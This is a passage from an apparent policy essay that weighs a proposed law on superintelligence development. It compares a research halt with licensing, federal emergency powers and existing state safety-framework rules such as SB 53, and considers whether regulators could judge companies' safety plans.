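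This is a strong objection to a law with only the first two paragraphs of the sample clause. Paragraph (d) partly addresses it. A company that knew of no adequate safeguard for superintelligence could not lawfully build it, which would amount to a halt for that company until it had one. The work would also help treaty negotiators, who would need the same tests and inspectors. But a state or national rule would not bind developers abroad. Supporters of a halt could also reply that a company may discover what it has built only after training it, so they would want to stop the research well before then.

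Licensing would be less restrictive than a halt. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models, and OpenAI has more recently called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". A licensing law requires the company to show that its model is safe before proceeding, whereas the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act require the government to show that the model is dangerous. Licensing is better suited to irreversible harm, since officials may not get a second chance to gather evidence. Paragraph (d) amounts to a licensing requirement, so people who support planning but oppose licensing would have to leave it out.

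Others think the present laws already go too far. The executive order of December 2025 says that fifty different sets of state rules would burden companies, especially start-ups. The concern about start-ups applies little to SB 53, because its revenue threshold exempts them from writing frameworks. The objection to conflicting rules is also weak for now, because California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same list. It would be much stronger if each state chose its own levels, tests and dates, which is a good reason to prefer a single national clause.

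The more serious worry is that officials who could not tell a good safeguard from a bad one might approve every plan, as the oil regulator approved BP's, or refuse every plan to protect themselves. If they delayed a model that could have found a new antibiotic, people who might have lived would die, and nobody would hold a hearing about their deaths. A legislature might therefore start with paragraphs (a) and (b) and add the approval requirement only after the office had shown that it could judge the plans. But a company could then reach the first level while officials were still learning.

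Those two paragraphs would be a small burden for a company that thinks superintelligence is remote. If the office set each filing date by counting back from the developer's own forecast, a company that honestly put its 10% date in 2040 would have to file almost nothing beyond the forecast until the late 2030s. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it hard to give so late a date for automated research after their public forecasts.
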